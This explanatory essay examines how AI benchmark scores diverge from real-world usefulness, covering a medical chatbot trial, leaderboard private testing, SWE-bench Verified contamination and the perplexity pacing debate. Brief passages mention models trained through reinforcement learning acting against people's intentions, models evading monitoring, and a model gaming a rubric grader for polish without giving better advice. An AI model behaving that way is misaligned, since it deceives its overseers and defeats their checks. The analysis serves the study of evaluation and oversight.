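Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants imagined being the patient, chose what to do, and named the conditions they had considered. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches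 or their own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with a model, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, far less often than when they were given the full scenario, and many participants then failed to include it in their answer. That failure is partly understandable, because a model suggested 2.2 conditions on average and only 34% of its suggestions were right.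 The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Existing tests would not have predicted this. The Oxford researchers gave the models exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while participants using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers also replaced the participants with models that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than real people did, and they did well on different scenarios than people did.

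The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants also read about symptoms instead of feeling them. Frightened patients might describe their symptoms less clearly, or they might try harder. The trial therefore gives a poor estimate of how often today's chatbots help, but it is good evidence that a model's score when tested alone can be far from the result when a person uses it.

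Even medically trained people can get little benefit from an AI that performs better than they do. The Oxford researchers cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model helped doctors only marginally with diagnosis. In both, the AI alone did better than the professionals did with or without it.

### What a better benchmark can fix

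*Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) divides the reasons for such gaps into task assumptions and outcome assumptions. Task assumptions are about the test conditions, for instance that patients describe their symptoms as fully as doctors do. Outcome assumptions are about whether the test scores what ultimately matters, for instance that a correct diagnosis from the model leads the patient to the right decision. The paper applies this distinction to the Oxford trial's 61-point drop in naming a relevant condition.

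| What the test assumes | What happens in use | Part of the gap | Kind of assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor writes the question | Patients leave things out | 12 points | Task |
| The model answers once | Patient and model have a conversation | 19 points | Task |
| The model's answer is the result | The patient decides what to believe | 30 points | Outcome |

A better benchmark could fix the task assumptions, which account for 31 of the 61 points, by using messages from real patients and scoring the model over a whole conversation. Raman and colleagues argue that the other 30 points require observing real people, because no benchmark can simulate whether a patient will follow advice. The failure of the simulated patients supports this argument, at least for simulations of that quality.

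Developers can reduce the loss at this last step by changing how the model gives advice, because a patient who receives one clear recommendation has an easier choice than one who receives a list that is two-thirds wrong. The claim that this step depends entirely on human behaviour is therefore too strong. But developers can't tell whether a change has worked without asking patients.

The line between the two kinds is also less sharp in software. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rest on an assumption about the outcome, that a project would want any code that passes the tests. FrontierCode corrects much of this without a field trial, because maintainers could list in advance what they would reject. But nobody can know beforehand whether the merged code will cause trouble in two years, or whether the patient with the headache will call an ambulance.

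A developer could afford to repeat the Oxford team's trial before every major release. The scenarios and the doctors' answers are already written, and the participants received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. Trials with people are slow, which is a serious drawback when models change every few months, but much of the delay in this case came after the experiment. The team collected its data between August and October 2024 and published the results in February 2026.

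## How does reliance on benchmarks shape reported progress?

Developers who expect people to judge a model by its scores have a reason to aim at the tests, and this can be useful. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel et al., 2024) describes how DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for a standard test of speech recognition in the 1980s. Instead of waiting for infrequent evaluations, researchers could make a change, check the score, and keep the change if the score rose, a method known as hill climbing. This works as long as the changes that raise the score also make the system better.

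### The life cycle of a benchmark

A test becomes prominent when it separates strong models from weak ones and is cheap to run. Developers then train on similar material, use the test to choose between versions of a model, and adjust the software that runs the model on it. At release, they decide which results to publish, and most of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues counted in 2025 appeared in only one developer's announcements. Scores rise until the leading models are nearly tied, and then developers move to a harder test. Developers don't always drop a test when it is found to be faulty, and they kept reporting Humanity's Last Exam after audits had found many wrong answers in its answer key.

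*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the popular version of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's own version was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. For benchmarks, the regularity is that models with higher scores are better at the work. It weakens when developers find ways to raise the score without making the models better at the work.

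A benchmark score can remain informative after it becomes a target, contrary to the popular version of Goodhart's law. Suppose a model scores 60% on both a public test and a fresh set of similar tasks written after its training ended. The developer spends a year aiming at the public test, and the next model scores 85% on it and 78% on another fresh set of equal difficulty. Of the 25-point gain, 18 points carry over to new tasks and 7 are specific to the public test. If the next model had scored 61% on that fresh set, almost the whole gain would have been specific to the public test.

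Using a benchmark as a target does more harm when developers can easily raise the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. When software checks a mathematical proof, a model has almost no way to score except by proving the theorem. Scores are easier to inflate when people vote on which of two answers they prefer, because a friendlier tone can win votes without making the answer more accurate.

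### Publishing the best of 27 models

Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models' answers, has no answer key to leak and gets new questions every day. Singh and colleagues still found that it favoured a few large companies in several ways. They analysed about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025.

The site let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs in that period.

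If a developer tests several versions of a model and picks the best score, that score will tend to be too high even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is partly luck, because it depends on who votes and what they vote on. If the standard error is 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will on average score about 20 points above their true level, while a single submission will on average score at its true level.

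Singh and colleagues demonstrated this on the site itself.

| Models submitted | Scores | Other models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 and 1069 | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 and 1097 | 9 |

The gap between the identical copies was well within the margins of error of about 20 points either way. A developer who could hide the lower score would still have gained four places. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how much private testing helps in simulations, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The researchers couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they don't know how much Meta gained.

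Access to data was unequal too. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. This is partly because the site showed some companies' models far more often. On their busiest days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of the votes, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. The site had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but officially listed only 47 as retired.

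Chatbot Arena data is valuable because developers can train on it. In an experiment with a fixed training budget, Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test whose results closely track Chatbot Arena's rankings, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. This is unusually direct evidence of Goodhart's law because the researchers changed the training data themselves and measured the effect.

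Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the study after noticing that the site rarely showed Cohere's model. They disclose this, and they gave the operators their recommendations before publication. They recommended that the site publish every score permanently, limit private versions to perhaps three at a time, and choose which models to show based on how uncertain their scores were.

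LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the findings. It replied that any developer could submit models, so a company that chose to submit fewer was not treated unfairly. It also saw no sense in publishing scores for unreleased models that nobody else could try, but said it would change how it samples models. The point about unreleased models is reasonable, but it doesn't resolve the statistical objection. The site could publish the number of versions tested without naming them, and score the chosen one only on votes cast after its release, so that lucky votes before release wouldn't inflate its score. A developer would still benefit from picking the version that voters liked best, but this would mislead only readers who take the score as a measure of expertise rather than popularity.

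### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified went through the whole life cycle in about two years. It came from SWE-bench, a 2023 collection of 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Some of the automated tests in SWE-bench rejected correct fixes, and some instructions were too vague, so OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewing each one, and kept 500.

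| Date | Event | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI releases SWE-bench Verified | |
| About August 2025 | It has become a standard part of model announcements | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | OpenAI stops reporting it | 80.9% |
| September 2026 | Vals AI has archived it as saturated | 97.0% |

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flawed problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

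| Fault | Share of audited problems |
|---|---|
| The tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| The tests check for features the instructions never mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

One problem asks for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the instructions. An engineer who solved the problem correctly but chose another name would fail the tests.

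The audit also found that some of the answers had been in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that wasn't in the instructions, and in its written reasoning the model reproduced the setting from memory of the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. All three reproduced details of some original fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID number.

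The 59.4% figure is a share of 138 difficult problems, not of all 500. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If those 82 had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6% without inside knowledge or lucky guesses. The best score, 80.9%, was already close to that limit.

Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 first at 97.0% on 1 September 2026. If that score covers all 500 problems, the model failed 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered faulty. Perhaps it had memorized the hidden requirements, or had become better at predicting what a project's maintainers would have done. Some of the faults may also have been less serious than the auditors thought. The score can't distinguish between these explanations, which is a good reason to stop using it as evidence of progress.

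Scores can also rise without any change in the models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which by September 2026 labelled the benchmark "Flawed", reports that the same models did significantly better after Epoch upgraded the software connecting them to the test and raised their token limits in February 2026. Epoch had earlier found that changing this software alone could alter GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. By comparison, the best score had risen by only six points in the half-year before OpenAI's audit. Epoch now also deletes each project's later history before a run, because a model could otherwise look up the human solution.

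OpenAI still considers results from the benchmark's first years a strong signal of progress, and models that failed most of its problems in 2024 could not have done the software work that agents do now. The benchmark stopped being useful near the top of its range, where faulty problems and memorized answers made up a large share of what was left.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The benchmark's public set has 731 problems in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, though it was rarer and no model reproduced a complete fix. The original SWE-bench team has released ProgramBench, in which models write whole programs from scratch. Once again, harder tests of the same general skill are replacing an older benchmark.

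### Who relies on the scores?

Experienced buyers seem to treat benchmarks as a first filter. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the US who worked in research, product development or policy, and who had used benchmarks or decided not to. A low score could stop a company from deploying a model, but a high score wasn't enough to get it deployed. Product teams often wrote their own tests because the public ones were too far from their work. Hardy and colleagues cite a study that shows why. None of the five AI tools studied in a US hospital met the expectations created by their accuracy on expert-labelled data.

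Nineteen specialists, recruited partly through professional networks, may be more cautious than most buyers. A model can also perform worse for a buyer than its published score indicates. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test, depending on which programming interface connected the model to the test.

Journalists report scores to people who will never read the original documents, and details can get lost. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed, but that figure came from an audit of only the 138 hardest of its 500 problems. A reader would conclude that most of the benchmark was broken, although the audit had found flaws in about a sixth of it.

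Regulators and safety teams use benchmark scores to judge risk, a use the EU's AI Act provides for. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company built the test partly for its Preparedness Framework, the system it uses to decide how dangerous a model might be. A model's ability to complete software tasks on its own was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for autonomy.

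The same benchmark fault can have opposite effects on a buyer and a safety team. A model that has memorised the answers scores too high, so a company may buy a model that programs worse than it expected. When the tests reject correct solutions, the score is too low, and a safety team may underestimate what the model can do on its own. SWE-bench Verified had both faults, so neither group could correct the scores by assuming that they were all a bit too high.

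Forecasters use benchmark scores to estimate how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI found that the best score on its composite capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as in the two years before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. Growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, sped up by 40% in October 2024. The results support each other, but both depend heavily on tasks that software can check. After studying whether maintainers would accept AI-written code, METR advised forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence among several.

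Saturation also makes forecasting harder just when progress is fast. A test that every leading model passes can show that they have all reached a certain level, but not how far beyond it they are. In a November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the abilities models need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming more difficult to measure.

### The dispute over perplexity

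In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a yardstick that doesn't depend on exam questions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Researchers usually work with its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and p(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower values are better. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Developers measure log-perplexity after pretraining and often call it pretraining loss.

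OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for 13 of its models, tested on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when models reach the range from 0.70 to 0.68. Crossing that range would take 11 months at the old rate and less than seven weeks at the new one.

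Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

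Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but described three drawbacks of using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures for OpenAI's models on a composite capability score.

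| Comparison | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower (better) for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. It would give almost no probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be very high. This reverses the usual form of Goodhart's law. Loss has held up so well in research because developers can't easily fake a low loss on text the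 model has never seen, but a limit would reward them for faking a high one, which is easy.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

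Companies would also have trouble comparing their figures. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, but one divides it into 150 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.60, and the second looks much better. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would solve this, but everyone would still need to use the same passage, and OpenAI's comes from private code.

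Kaplan's evidence is convincing against a limit based on perplexity alone, but less so against Pachocki's proposal, which included other measurements. Pachocki had also already acknowledged that perplexity ignores advances outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues similarly conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, but less good than other ways to slow development. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring overall capability would again require benchmarks, so it would still matter which work they cover. Coverage is also a problem for perplexity on a codebase, which measures how well a model predicts code and related text, but not whether it can tell a patient how specialists are divided.

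### Has progress followed what is easy to check?

Critics argue that benchmark scores exaggerate how much models have improved, and that the real improvement has been mostly in tasks that are easy to check. The evidence from Chatbot Arena and SWE-bench Verified mainly supports the first claim. The second is harder to assess, because a field without good tests also lacks good evidence of how much models have improved in it.

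There are several reasons to believe the second claim. Maths and programming suit reinforcement learning because software can supply the reward, and Epoch AI notes that the acceleration in 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. Benchmarks also influence which models reach the public. According to Singh and colleagues, a developer typically ends up with several candidates that are good at different things, and a clear lead on a leaderboard can decide which one it releases. A candidate that is better at admitting uncertainty would lose that comparison if no prominent test rewarded this skill. Hardy and colleagues say that the mere existence of a benchmark can make a research subfield grow.

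However, developers have strong reasons besides benchmark scores to build models that code well. Customers pay for coding agents, and AI that writes code can help build the next model. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. A company that wants AI to contribute to such breakthroughs would put coding first even without public benchmarks.

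This explanation works less well for contest maths. Few customers need the answer to an AIME problem, yet developers highlighted AIME 2025 more often than any other test that year. They may have valued it as practice in reasoning, but if so, they probably chose it over practice in settling disputes, for example, because a program can mark the answers.

The most likely explanation is that benchmark makers and developers both favor tasks that are easy to check. A task that can be checked automatically is easy to put in a benchmark and easy to use as a training reward, so scores and abilities on such tasks would rise together even if nobody cared about leaderboards. If so, publishing a trusted benchmark for mediation wouldn't do much by itself, because a developer would also need a way to judge thousands of practice mediations. Models that grade against rubrics may provide one, but a model trained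 to score well with such a grader might write more polished memos without giving better advice.

### Proofs that were not in any answer key

The mathematical results of 2026 are a useful test of both claims. AI systems solved several long-standing open problems, including some that OpenAI cited when it announced GPT-6 Astra. No model could have memorised the solutions, because nobody had found them. Software has also checked some of the proofs line by line.

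These results are strong evidence that rising maths scores reflected real gains in ability. Exposure to old problems may explain some of the rise on particular contests, but models that had only learned to pass exams would not have gone on to prove new theorems. OpenAI's pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on any maths exam, also began to fall faster in the same year. Developers aimed at one maths test after another until each was too easy to be useful, and the resulting models could do the work the tests were supposed to represent.

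The proofs fit well with the claim that progress has favoured what is easy to check, because a formal proof is about the easiest expert work to check. Evidence against the claim would have to be a result of similar importance in a field such as history, management or diplomacy.

The lack of a comparably famous result in those fields is weaker evidence than it looks, because such a result would also be harder to recognise. A proof checker can verify a new theorem within hours, but historians might argue for ten years over a new explanation of why a war began. An AI system could therefore have written an important explanation in 2026 without anyone yet being able to show that it was important.
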